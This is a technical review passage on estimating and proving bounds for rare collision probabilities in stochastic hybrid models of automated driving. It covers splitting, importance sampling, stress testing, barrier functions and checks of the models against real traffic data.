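Programs often simulate random jumps using the "remaining local time" $q$, an exponential random number that counts down to the next jump. Splitting can fail badly if the copies keep the original's value of $q$.

For Ma and Blom's driver in fog, $q$ determines how long the reaction takes. The particles with the largest $q$ get closest to the wall. If the program copies these particles together with their $q$, all eleven copies of a survivor brake at the same instant. The next level then selects the longest delays from the same small set, and a longer delay can never appear. Whether a trial contains a crash therefore depends on the original 1,000 draws, as in plain simulation.

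The solution is to draw a new $q$ for every particle at the start of each level. The distribution of the delay stays correct because exponential variables are memoryless. Blom, Ma and Bakker found in 2018 that the way a program samples jumps can determine whether the method works. Ma and Blom then explained the effect and measured it against exact answers. The table shows their results without motion noise for a delay parameter of 0.8 seconds, where the true crash probability is $6.98 \times 10^{-5}$. They ran 100 trials of 1,000 particles with each method.

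| Method | Average estimate | Trials above zero | Relative error of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4% | 284% |
| Splitting, $q$ inherited | $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4% | 272% |
| Splitting, $q$ redrawn | $6.97 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100% | 21% |
| Splitting, random jumps simulated directly | $6.95 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100% | 20% |

The error formula above, applied to the average number of survivors at each level, predicts an error of 20% for the third method, so it is a good guide when the levels are well chosen. For a delay parameter of 0.6 seconds, the true probability is $4.08 \times 10^{-8}$, and splitting with a redrawn $q$ estimated it as $4.06 \times 10^{-8}$. Plain simulation and splitting with an inherited $q$ produced no crashes.

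The inherited $q$ causes *particle depletion*, in which the whole set descends from very few survivors. Ma and Blom counted the distinct particles among the survivors and averaged the counts over the successful trials. With an inherited $q$, the average fell from 93 at the second level to 7.6 at the third, 1.4 at the fourth and 1 at the last, whereas with a redrawn $q$ it stayed between 82 and 99.

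The number of different survivors can also be a misleading guide to the quality of an estimate. When Ma and Blom simulated the random jumps directly, without $q$, all survivors of the first four levels were identical, yet the estimates were just as good. The survivors were identical because, without noise, every driver who has not yet reacted reaches a given point at the same time and speed, but the copies still drew separate reaction times afterwards. When Ma and Blom added noise to the car's position, nearly all particles differed, but with an inherited $q$ one trial still had an error of 244%, because the particles differed in position and the outcome depended on the reaction.

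### When a rare mode decides the outcome

Depletion is a bigger problem in large models. For the advanced air traffic design with 490 discrete modes and 28 continuous dimensions, the analysts needed a very large number of particles to prevent it.

More particles may not be enough if most of the risk comes from a mode that few of them enter. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) simulated two aircraft that start about 250 kilometres apart and fly head-on at 240 metres per second. Their eight levels ranged from a predicted conflict several minutes ahead to physical contact. Ordinary splitting typically gave estimates of zero from the fourth level onwards, because in nearly all particles the aircraft had working communications and avoided each other.

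Blom, Bakker and Krystul therefore sorted the modes into four groups, according to whether global communication and one aircraft's decision-making loop were each up or down. They kept 5,000 particles in each group and made switches between groups more frequent than in reality. To correct for this, they gave each particle a weight. When a particle switches groups, the program multiplies its weight by the true probability of the switch and divides it by the probability used in the simulation. The estimate for a level is then the total weight of the particles that reach it, instead of their number.

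Ten runs of this method gave an average collision probability of $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, with a standard deviation of $0.08 \times 10^{-7}$. Encounters in which only global communication was down contributed 98.4% of the risk. When Blom, Bakker and Krystul made the relevant systems 100 times more reliable, the collision probability fell by a factor of 100, as one would expect if their failures cause the risk.

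The same problem would arise if ER misread EL's indicator in one encounter out of a thousand. In a trial with 100 particles, there is a 90% chance that ER reads the indicator correctly in all of them, and the estimate would then be far below one in a thousand. In most of the other trials, ER would misread the indicator in a single particle, which would survive every level and fill the set with its copies, giving an estimate of about one in a hundred. The estimate would be right on average over many trials, but someone who ran only five would have a 60% chance of missing the main cause of collisions. Starting half of the particles with a misread indicator, at a correspondingly low weight, would avoid this.

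The best way to copy particles can change when they carry weights. Ma found that, with sampling per mode, multinomial splitting and its residual version both did better than fixed assignment, which makes it harder to account for the weights.

### The published figures for ER and EL

Zaker and colleagues ran the lane-change model with five awareness ranges and report the average of 100 trials, each with 100 particles. They also give plain simulation results for comparison. The second column of the table converts the awareness range into the distance between the centres of cars that are side by side.

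| Awareness factor $\mu_r$ | Distance at which ER detects EL | Splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 3.60 m | $1.9131 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.8000 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1.6275 | 3.71 m | $8.6350 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.9000 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1.6725 | 3.81 m | $7.6300 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 3.87 m | $2.8725 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 3.96 m | $5.4320 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 |

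Detecting EL about 35 centimetres earlier reduces the estimated collision probability by a factor of about 350. The two methods agree to within 10% at the two shortest ranges. Zaker and colleagues take the zeros in the last three rows as evidence that splitting is superior and precise. Abate and colleagues repeated this conclusion when they adopted the scenario as a benchmark in 2025.

A nonzero estimate can still be imprecise. The table gives no confidence intervals, although they could have been calculated from the spread of the 100 trials. It also reports five significant digits, more than 100 trials of 100 particles can support.

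If plain simulation also used 100 times 100 runs, every result in its column would be a multiple of $10^{-4}$, but neither $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ nor $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ is. One million runs would explain both figures, as 180 and 79 collisions. But if the collision probability at the third range is $7.63 \times 10^{-6}$, a million runs would produce 7.63 collisions there on average, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-7.63}$, or about 0.05%. Zaker and colleagues do not state the number of plain runs. They may have used fewer at the longer ranges, or the splitting estimate at the third range may be too high.

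The levels are also poorly placed. ER detects EL when ellipses of 1.58 to 1.74 times the collision size touch, so the first two levels, at 2.0 and 1.8, come before ER can react to EL. Almost every run reaches these two levels, so the remaining four must account for nearly all of the reduction in probability.

A rough calculation shows how uneven those four are. Assume that the cars start level and at the same moment, that only the reaction delay varies, and that ER is safe as soon as it reacts. At the longest range, the probabilities of passing from one level to the next are then about 74%, 17%, 2% and 0.08%. With 100 particles, about two reach the fifth level, and fewer than one trial in ten gets a particle to the sixth. A successful trial with 74, 17, 2 and 1 survivors gives an estimate of

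$$0.74 \times 0.17 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-5},$$

which adds $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the average of 100 trials. The published value of $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ would correspond to about two such trials. If so, its relative error is around 70%, and another set of 100 trials could easily give zero or three times as much. The real number of successful trials may be different, but Zaker and colleagues could settle the question by publishing it.

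### Placing the levels

Under the same assumptions, levels at 1.39, 1.27, 1.18, 1.11, 1.05 and 1.00 times the collision size would each have a probability of about 11%. Most are close to the collision because the reaction rate grows with time, so a driver who has waited two seconds is unlikely to wait another half second.

A program can also find such levels automatically. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which typically keeps the same fraction of runs at each stage, choosing the most advanced, and sets the next level at the least advanced run it keeps. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) reports that too few levels cause most runs to die out, while too many waste computing time.

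Distance is sometimes the wrong measure of progress towards a rare event. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) shows that levels based only on a system's discrete state are ineffective when the rare event requires unlikely timing. Dengler and colleagues give the example of a backup power supply that fails after 9.8 to 12 time units and a mains connection that fails after 18 to 20. The system fails soonest if the backup fails early, is repaired quickly and fails early again, just before the mains fails late. A program that draws all the failure times at the start rarely gets a suitable combination.

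Dengler and colleagues instead redraw each timer given the time already elapsed, which is the same idea as redrawing $q$. They also prove that if the program redraws the timers and every timer can take any value from zero to infinity, then a measure of progress that accounts for the order of the timers is identical to one that ignores the timers. Their measure counts the discrete events still needed to reach the target, whereas ER's levels measure distance, so the theorem does not apply to those levels directly. But a Rayleigh delay is unbounded, and the theorem suggests that the levels need not depend on $q$ once the program redraws it.

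### How much depends on the tail of the delay

The lane-change figures depend mainly on ER's longest reaction delays. Over three seconds, motion noise changes the distance between ER and EL by about 2.5 centimetres. Just before they touch, the two cars close that distance in 0.06 seconds. This would change the collision probability at the longest range by roughly 15%.

If the delay alone determines whether a collision occurs, each published collision probability equals $e^{-s^2/(2\mu_d^2)}$ for some critical delay $s$. With $\mu_d = 0.6$ seconds, $s$ is about 2.5 seconds for the highest published probability and 3.2 seconds for the lowest.

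The steering rule gives ER about 2.5 seconds at the shortest range, which fits the published result, but only about 3.1 seconds at the longest. A delay above 3.1 seconds has a probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, three times the published figure. Allowing for the time ER needs to turn back would widen this gap, because ER would have to react sooner. The difference could come from different starting positions or from the small number of successful trials, since an average that depends on a few rare successes is usually below the true value and occasionally far above it.

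As with the driver in fog, delay distributions with the same mean give very different probabilities that ER reacts too late. The table shows these probabilities at the shortest and longest ranges for three distributions with a mean of 0.75 seconds. The log-normal distribution also has the same standard deviation as the Rayleigh.

| Distribution of the delay | Longer than 2.5 s | Longer than 3.1 s | Reduction |
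|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 106-fold |
| Log-normal | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4-fold |
| Exponential | $3.6 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ | 2-fold |

With a log-normal delay, the collision probability at the longest range would be about 550 times as high as with a Rayleigh delay, and the benefit of a longer awareness range would nearly disappear. The 350-fold reduction in the published table therefore results largely from how quickly the tail of a Rayleigh distribution falls.

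Measurements cannot easily show which tail is right. If the Rayleigh distribution were correct, an engineer would have to record more than 600,000 reactions to see one longer than 3.1 seconds. For an automated car, it would be more productive to look for specific causes of long delays, such as lost radio messages or an overloaded processor, and to give each its own mode and rate.

### Importance sampling

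*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common by changing the probabilities in the simulation, and then corrects for the change. If $p(s)$ is the true density of the delay $s$ and $g(s)$ is the density used in the simulation, then

$$\gamma = \int \mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}(s)\,p(s)\,ds = \int \mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}}(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{g(s)}\,g(s)\,ds.$$

Each simulated collision counts as $p(s)/g(s)$ of a collision instead of one.

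This works very well for ER if a collision depends only on the delay. If the program draws Rayleigh delays with a parameter of 2.2 seconds instead of 0.6, about 37% of them exceed 3.1 seconds, and a collision with a delay of 3.2 seconds counts as 0.000026 of a collision. About 1,800 runs then give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 63 million for plain simulation.

The calculation depends on knowing in advance how collisions happen. Suppose ER also misread EL's indicator once in 100,000 encounters. This would add $10^{-5}$ to the collision probability, six times the contribution of slow reactions. But 1,800 runs would have only a 2% chance of including even one misreading, so the estimate would almost certainly be far too low, despite an apparent error of only 10%.

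Changing many random variables at once also makes the weights of the runs vary widely, which is why Zaker and colleagues chose splitting. Suppose a program shifts each of 1,000 normally distributed noise terms by a tenth of its standard deviation. The weight of a run is a product of 1,000 ratios, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 3.2. Two runs whose log weights are one standard deviation apart differ in weight by a factor of about 24, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

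Ma derived the optimal form of importance sampling for a GSHS. In general, this form depends on the Brownian motion and is difficult to compute. Ma also extended a practical approximation to systems of redundant components that fail and are repaired, provided that the continuous state never jumps. ER meets neither condition because it has no redundant components and its clock jumps back to zero.

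*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the missing confidence intervals by proposing an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of weighted runs.

### Testing commercial driving software

Splitting requires saving a run partway through and restarting it from that point. This is easy for the lane-change model, whose state is a short list of numbers, but commercial driving software has internal memory that a tester may be unable to copy. *Subset simulation* avoids the problem by starting every run from the beginning. It changes the run's inputs, such as the starting distances, and accepts changes that keep the run within the current level.

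*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, recommends subset simulation to estimate the failure probability of software whose inner workings are hidden. In the study it draws on, a program learned the distribution of traffic scenarios from recorded data and then generated increasingly dangerous ones. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already used similar techniques and that the main limitation was the large number of variables needed to describe a scenario.

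Other methods search for failures without estimating their probability. Warner and colleagues tested two on the truck planner in a scenario where a car cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose the error at each moment. It rewards likely errors and penalises runs that end without a collision, with a larger penalty the further the car stayed from the truck. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generative model on random error sequences, then retrains it on the most dangerous 30% of the sequences it generates.

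| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-density of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

The 94.6% measures how good the search is at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Estimating that probability would require weighting each collision by the ratio of the true density to the density used in the search, as in importance sampling, which Warner and colleagues do not do. The last column of the table shows that stress testing found collisions that need much less likely errors. It also tended towards *mode collapse*, in which all the failures follow one pattern. Diffusion-based sampling needed over 20 times as much computation per collision but found more varied and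 more likely failures.

Warner and colleagues based the error model on the largest error that a safety specification would allow, not on measurements of a real sensor. Its standard deviation along the road is one metre plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should therefore be at least as safe. This is plausible for the size of the errors but less certain for their timing, because the model draws each error independently, while a real sensor may be wrong in the same direction for several seconds.

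The test shows that results on simple driver models may not hold for real software. When the Intelligent Driver Model replaced the commercial planner, 40.1% of the plain runs ended in a collision, so no rare-event method is needed for that model.

Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of the collisions found by stress testing into three groups and computed a typical error sequence for each. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. An analyst could combine this kind of search with estimation by assigning a separate group of particles to each error pattern, as Blom, Bakker and Krystul did with failed communications, and then estimating how much each pattern adds to the collision probability.

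## Proving an upper bound on the collision probability

A simulated collision probability always has a sampling error, which can be as large as the estimate when collisions are rare. A proof avoids this error by establishing an upper bound on the model's collision probability that holds for every starting state in a chosen set, not just those sampled. The bound may be far above the true probability, so a proved bound of one in a thousand is compatible with a risk of one in a billion.

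### Dividing the state space into cells

One kind of proof replaces the model with a Markov chain that has finitely many states. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, describe software that does this for discrete-time models. For vehicles whose steering rule is already fixed, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the range of each variable into intervals, which divides the state space into box-shaped cells.
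2. Label each cell as safe or as a collision. Count everything outside the grid as a collision too, because the calculation cannot follow the system there.
3. For each pair of cells, find the lowest and the highest probability of moving from one to the other in one time step, over all points in the starting cell.
4. Work out the collision probability step by step, always choosing the transition probabilities within these limits that make it highest.

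If $V_k(i)$ is the upper bound on the probability of a collision within $k$ steps from cell $i$, the last operation is

$$V_{k+1}(i) = \max_p \sum_j p_j V_k(j), \qquad p_{\min}(i,j) \le p_j \le p_{\max}(i,j), \qquad \sum_j p_j = 1,$$

with $V = 1$ in every collision cell. Taking the minimum instead gives a lower bound.

In an invented example, two cars are either "far" or "near". From "far", they become near with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 per step. From "near", they collide with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 and move apart with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. If they start far apart, the probability of a collision within three steps is between 0.0024 and 0.0245. Smaller cells would narrow the range of each transition probability and bring the two bounds closer.

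An older method represents each cell by a single point. According to Wooding and Lavaei, its error can grow in proportion to the number of time steps, so it gives no guarantee over an unlimited period. Probability intervals avoid this problem because they contain the true values for every point in the cell.

The main obstacle is the number of cells. The table assumes ten intervals per variable and eight bytes for each stored probability.

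| Continuous variables | Cells | Pairs of cells | Memory for both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $10^6$ | 16 megabytes |
| 5 | 100,000 | $10^{10}$ | 160 gigabytes |
| 15 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{30}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{31}$ bytes |

ER and EL together have fifteen continuous variables. Deleting the four that hold ER's copy of EL would leave eleven, and then replacing the two cars' positions along the road with the difference between them would leave ten. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would still give ten billion cells for each pair of modes. Ten intervals are also too few, because on a three-lane road each interval of position across the road would be 1.05 metres wide, whereas the shortest and longest awareness ranges in the lane-change model differ by only 0.36 metres.

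IMPaCT spreads the work over many processors, which divides the computing time by the number of threads, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wooding and Lavaei report a 14-dimensional case study. In 14 dimensions, splitting each variable into two intervals gives 16,384 cells, and splitting it into three gives 4.8 million.

### Barrier functions

The other kind of proof needs no grid. It uses a *barrier function* $B$, which assigns a number to every state. The number is never negative, is small where the system starts and large at a collision, and grows slowly on average. Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei (2024), in *PRoTECT*, state the conditions for discrete time as

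$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le \gamma && \text{for every starting state},\\
B(x) &\ge \lambda && \text{for every collision state},\\
\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] &\le B(x) + c && \text{for every state}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are levels of the function, not the reach probability and jump rate of earlier sections.

To derive the bound, freeze each run at the moment it collides. The average of $B$ over all runs starts at $\gamma$ or less and rises by at most $c$ per step, so after $T$ steps it is at most $\gamma + cT$. If a share $P$ of the runs has collided, those runs alone contribute at least $\lambda P$ to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore $\lambda P \le \gamma + cT$, and

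$$P \le \frac{\gamma + cT}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose a car's distance $x$ from the centre of its lane, in metres, follows $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The car starts within 0.1 metres of the centre and hits a wall if it strays one metre. If $B = x^2$, the expected next value of $B$ is $0.81x^2 + 0.0004$, which is at most $x^2 + 0.0004$. This gives $\gamma = 0.01$, $c = 0.0004$ and $\lambda = 1$. Over 100 steps, the collision probability is at most $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.

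The same car has very different bounds with other functions:

| $B(x)$ | $\gamma$ | $c$ | $\lambda$ | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.05 |
| $x^4$ | 0.0001 | 0.0000032 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| $e^{100x^2}$ | 2.7 | 0.043 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-43}$ |

All three bounds are correct. A weak bound may therefore say more about the choice of function than about the car.

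PRoTECT searches for polynomial barrier functions. It turns each condition into the requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. Such a polynomial is never negative, and an optimisation program can check the requirement. PRoTECT tries several degrees in parallel and keeps the best result. A polynomial of degree four in fifteen variables has 3,876 coefficients, far fewer than $10^{15}$ cells, but the search still slows down quickly as the number of variables grows. For examples without noise, it took 1.3 seconds with four variables and 172 seconds with eight.

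In continuous time, the third condition becomes $\mathcal{L}B \le c$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the generator and $T$ is now in seconds. PRoTECT accepts Brownian noise and Poisson shocks here, but its models have no modes. A GSHS needs a function for each mode, and no forced jump may raise $B$ on average. The generator already includes spontaneous jumps, so the proof doesn't need the extra variable that Zaker and colleagues add to simulate them.

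A simplified version of the lane change shows how this works. Suppose there is no motion noise, ER is safe as soon as it reacts, and the cars collide if the delay reaches $s$ seconds. While ER is waiting to react, let

$$B(\eta) = \exp\left(-\frac{s^2 - \eta^2}{2\mu_d^2}\right),$$

and let $B$ be zero once ER has reacted. As the clock $\eta$ runs, $B$ rises at the rate $(\eta/\mu_d^2)B$. Reactions, which reduce $B$ to zero, happen at the rate $\eta/\mu_d^2$ and so lower it on average by exactly as much. Hence $c = 0$. The function equals 1 at the collision and $e^{-s^2/(2\mu_d^2)}$ when the clock starts. For $s = 3.1$ and $\mu_d = 0.6$, the bound is 1.6 in a million, which is also the exact probability under these assumptions.

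Bounds this low are therefore possible, but the barrier function in this example is the collision probability itself, written as a function of the state. Nobody has a formula for this probability in the full model, and a low-degree polynomial may approximate it badly.

### What the tools achieved in competition

Abate and colleagues report results from six tools in the stochastic category of the 2025 ARCH competition, but none of them ran on the lane-change benchmark. The only figures for that benchmark come from splitting and plain simulation.

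Two tools, IMPaCT and AMYTISS, handled a much simpler vehicle model, with two variables for position and one for heading. A controller chooses the speed and steering every tenth of a second so that the vehicle reaches a target region without entering a forbidden one. IMPaCT took about 52 minutes with 7,938 cells and 30 possible control inputs, but Abate and colleagues give no success probability for this run. AMYTISS, which uses one representative point per cell, found a maximum success probability of about 0.99 in 337 seconds. That figure becomes a proved bound only after the discretisation error is subtracted.

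This vehicle has no other traffic around it, and its noise is very large, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 metres in each direction and 47 degrees in heading at every step. The results measure what the software can compute and don't indicate how safe a real car would be.

A third tool, IntervalMDP.jl, analysed the full seven-variable vehicle model using 157,500 cells. After about 31 hours, it returned a lower bound of zero on the success probability, because no cell lay entirely inside the target region. The zero is therefore a result of the grid and does not show that the vehicle would fail to reach the target.

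Simplifying the model first can help more than using a faster computer. On a seven-variable model of a heated building, IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells, but its guaranteed lower bound on the safety probability was below $10^{-10}$. SySCoRe first reduced the model to two variables and obtained a lower bound of 0.973 in 71 seconds. The comparison is rough because, as Abate and colleagues note, implementations of this benchmark use different equations.

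PRoTECT proved that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.75 for a chain of integrators, 0.80 for an oscillator, 0.95 for automated anaesthesia and 0.999 for building temperatures. (Wooding and colleagues call these bounds "confidence".) Even 0.999 allows a failure probability of one in a thousand, 10,000 times the $10^{-7}$ scale that matters for rare collisions. A proof of a $10^{-7}$ bound over 100 steps would allow $B$ to grow by at most a billionth of its collision value per step. Standard optimisation software is often less accurate than that.

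Very low bounds exist for models with little randomness. In a sewage benchmark with a single random variable, the tool ProbReach gave an upper bound of $9.15 \times 10^{-7}$ on the probability of an overflow in 33 seconds. But hpnmg, which integrates over the random variable directly, calculated $9.73 \times 10^{-7}$ with an estimated error of about $10^{-12}$. An upper bound cannot lie below the true value, so either the two tools analysed slightly different models or one of them made a numerical error. The reliability of a proof therefore depends on both the program and the model description.

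The competition had no stochastic category in 2024, and the 2026 proceedings (EasyChair's *ARCH26*) include reports for six other categories but not for a stochastic one. PRoTECT, one of the six tools from 2025, took part in the nonlinear category instead. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), on systems with piecewise constant dynamics, lists StochasticBarrier.jl, which was not among the 2025 tools. Neither the 2025 report nor the 2026 proceedings list a proved bound for the lane change.

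### Vehicles with unknown equations of motion

Both kinds of proof assume that the analyst knows the equations, which is rarely true of another manufacturer's car. Lavaei, Di Lillo and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Estimation of Collision Risks for Autonomous Vehicles*, construct barrier functions from data instead, one vehicle at a time. The function for vehicle $i$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[B_i(\text{next state})] \le \kappa_i B_i + \rho_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + \psi_i,$$

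where $w_i$ contains the states of the vehicles that influence it, $\kappa_i$ is less than one, and $\psi_i$ allows for noise.

The method samples states at random, observes what the vehicle does next, and chooses the coefficients of $B_i$ so that every condition holds at all the samples with some margin. If the conditions change no faster than a known rate as the state varies, the margin ensures that they also hold between samples. The sum of the $B_i$ then serves as a barrier function for the whole group.

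This proof requires independent samples, so each recorded run can supply only one. The analyst must also know a Lipschitz constant for the conditions and an upper limit on the variance of $B_i$ after one step. The vehicles must influence one another weakly enough that disturbances die out as they pass along the group (a *small-gain* condition).

Lavaei and colleagues applied the method to a simulated platoon of 100 vehicles. Each vehicle needed 244,993 samples, with eleven repetitions of each to average out the noise, for a total of about 2.7 million observed steps per vehicle. The repetitions must start from exactly the same state, which is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible on a road. The computation took 12 minutes per vehicle. They conclude with 98% confidence that the collision risk over 100 steps is at most 1%, although their formula gives 1.1%. The statistical confidence level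 allows for a 2% chance that the random data were misleading.

The 1% bounds the probability that all 100 vehicles are in their collision sets at once, not the probability that at least one vehicle collides. Each $B_i$ is at least 10 when vehicle $i$ is in its collision set, and the calculation uses the sum of these minimums, 1,000, as the collision level. The sum of the $B_i$ is certain to reach that level only if all 100 vehicles are in their collision sets. For the probability that at least one vehicle collides, Lavaei and colleagues offer a different theorem, which adds up the individual risks. With the platoon's numbers, each vehicle's risk is at most about 1.1%, so the bound for 100 vehicles is 110%, which gives no information because it exceeds 100%.

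There is also a problem with the published function. With $d$ for the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\nu$ for the speed relative to the leader, it is

$$B_i = -0.0008d^2 + 0.001d^4 + 0.0001d\nu + 0.14\nu^4 - 0.0006\nu^2.$$

At $d = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0$, a state within the permitted range, this is about $-0.00014$, but a barrier function cannot be negative. The platoon example therefore illustrates the method but does not establish a risk figure.

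Working vehicle by vehicle makes the computing time grow only in proportion to the number of vehicles, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables for each vehicle and its neighbours. The platoon example has three such variables. With ER's ten variables and EL's five, the same accuracy settings would require more than $10^{21}$ samples.

### When to simulate and when to prove

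For the full lane-change model, simulation with splitting is the only practical choice today.

Proof is worth the effort for smaller questions with known equations, especially where the starting state is uncertain. An engineer could prove that a steering rule keeps a car within a metre of its lane centre from any normal starting position, then leave these small deviations out of the collision model. Proof also works well for a risk that depends on one or two random quantities, such as ER's reaction delay.

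When it is feasible both to estimate the collision probability by simulation and to prove an upper bound on it, each result can be used to check the other. If the estimate lies well above the bound, and its sampling error is too small to explain the difference, either the two programs are analysing different models or one of them contains an error.

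## Checking the model against real traffic

A simulated estimate and a proved bound can agree and still be wrong about real traffic, because both depend on the model's assumptions. Only measurements can show whether real drivers signal, react and change lanes as the model assumes.

A GSHS suits this kind of accident. The delay between noticing and acting is part of ER's state, so an engineer can replace the delay's distribution with a measured one. The model has separate variables for ER's beliefs, so it can include a car that has misread an indicator or has not noticed another car. A forced jump reproduces the moment when ER abruptly gives up its plan.

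An analyst can also trace the cause of a simulated collision. The record of a run might show that ER detected EL 4.5 seconds after the start and was still in its reaction delay when the cars collided. Rerunning the encounter with the same random numbers and a shorter delay tests whether the delay caused the collision.

None of this makes the collision probability realistic. Zaker and colleagues assumed their parameters instead of fitting them to traffic data, so each assumption needs its own check.

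### Signals

In the model, every car that changes lane signals from the start. *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) checks this for 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg. *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures* (Lin and Bao) checks it for overtaking manoeuvres by 130 cars on American freeways.

| Data | Lane changes | Signal before the start | Signal only after the start | No signal |
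|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg | 1,791 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| American freeways | 31,211 | 36% | 35% | 29% |

The Gothenburg drivers were professional test drivers or people recruited within Volvo, which may explain their better signalling record. In the earlier studies of everyday driving that Jokhio and colleagues review, the share of lane changes that drivers signalled ranges from about 40% on a highway near Beijing to 92% in Ohio, where an observer sat in the car.

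Late signals hardly affect ER, because in the American data they came on average 1.0 to 1.3 seconds after the start, and ER does not detect EL until four or five seconds after it. Missing signals matter much more, since ER never reacts to a car it has classified as going straight. If 7% of the cars in EL's position did not signal, the collision probability would be at least 7%, nearly 400 times the highest published estimate. The model's assumption about signalling is reasonable if EL is automated and always signals, but far too optimistic if EL has a human driver.

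Drivers also signal less often when a lane change is unplanned. A report from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined 135 lane-change events, three of them crashes and the rest near-crashes. Drivers signalled in 85% of the planned changes to the left but in only 24% of the unplanned ones. A modeller should therefore add the mode "changing lane, indicator off", make its probability depend on the reason for the lane change, and let ER infer EL's intent from EL's motion as well as its indicator.

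### Reaction delays

For an automated car, the delay is mostly computing time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports delays measured on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The measurements cover perception to decision but exclude sensor capture and the response of the brakes and steering.

| Delay | Autoware vehicle | Rayleigh distribution in the model |
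|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.32 s | 0 s |
| Mean | 0.52 s | 0.75 s |
| 95th percentile | 0.79 s | 1.47 s |
| 99th percentile | 1.04 s | 1.82 s |
| Longest | 1.42 s | no limit |

Over this range the model is pessimistic. But the collision probability depends on delays of 2.5 seconds or more, and there are too few measurements to show how common those are. Five ten-minute runs at ten lidar frames a second give at most 30,000 delays. None was above three seconds, but that shows only that such delays are rarer than about one in 10,000, and the model's figure at the longest awareness range is under two in a million. A better model would have a minimum delay of about 0.3 seconds, a distribution fitted to the ordinary delays, and a separate mode for a stalled computer.

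Human delays have heavier tails than a Rayleigh distribution. According to *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014), nearly every study has found a right-skewed distribution, and several have found that a log-normal curve fits well. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* also uses a log-normal curve, for 706 reactions by 38 people taking back control from an automated car. A Rayleigh delay would therefore be too optimistic for a human in ER's place, by a factor of several hundred at the longest range.

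Some safety tests instead leave out the tail of long reaction times. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two reference drivers, based on UN Regulation 157, that react after exactly 0.35 and 0.6 seconds. With a constant delay of 0.6 seconds, ER would almost never collide with a signalling EL.

It can also be unclear when a delay begins. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real conflicts often have no clear event from which to measure it. For example, a car that drifts towards the line becomes suspicious gradually. The paper favours models in which surprising evidence accumulates until the driver responds. In a GSHS, the accumulated evidence would be a continuous variable, and the response would be a forced jump when that variable reaches a threshold.

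ER's delay affects only the decision to turn back, while its steering responds instantly. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed every command of a driving program in simulation. The driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with one second. The program also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the delay alone does not explain the whole drop. Still, a model with instant steering is likely to underestimate how much a slow computer worsens driving.

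### The length of a lane change

ER takes 14 seconds to complete nine tenths of its lane change. Real drivers are much faster. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, measured 2,905 lane changes by cars in highD, the German drone recordings. Lane changes to the left averaged 7.6 seconds and those to the right 7.8, with individual changes ranging from 3.6 to 21.6 seconds. At 20 to 25 metres per second, close to ER's speed, the averages were 8.1 and 8.6 seconds. Lin and Bao found averages between 6.2 and 6.8 seconds. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives only 4.3 seconds for highways. Studies define the start and end of a lane change differently, so a modeller has to apply one definition to both the model and the data.

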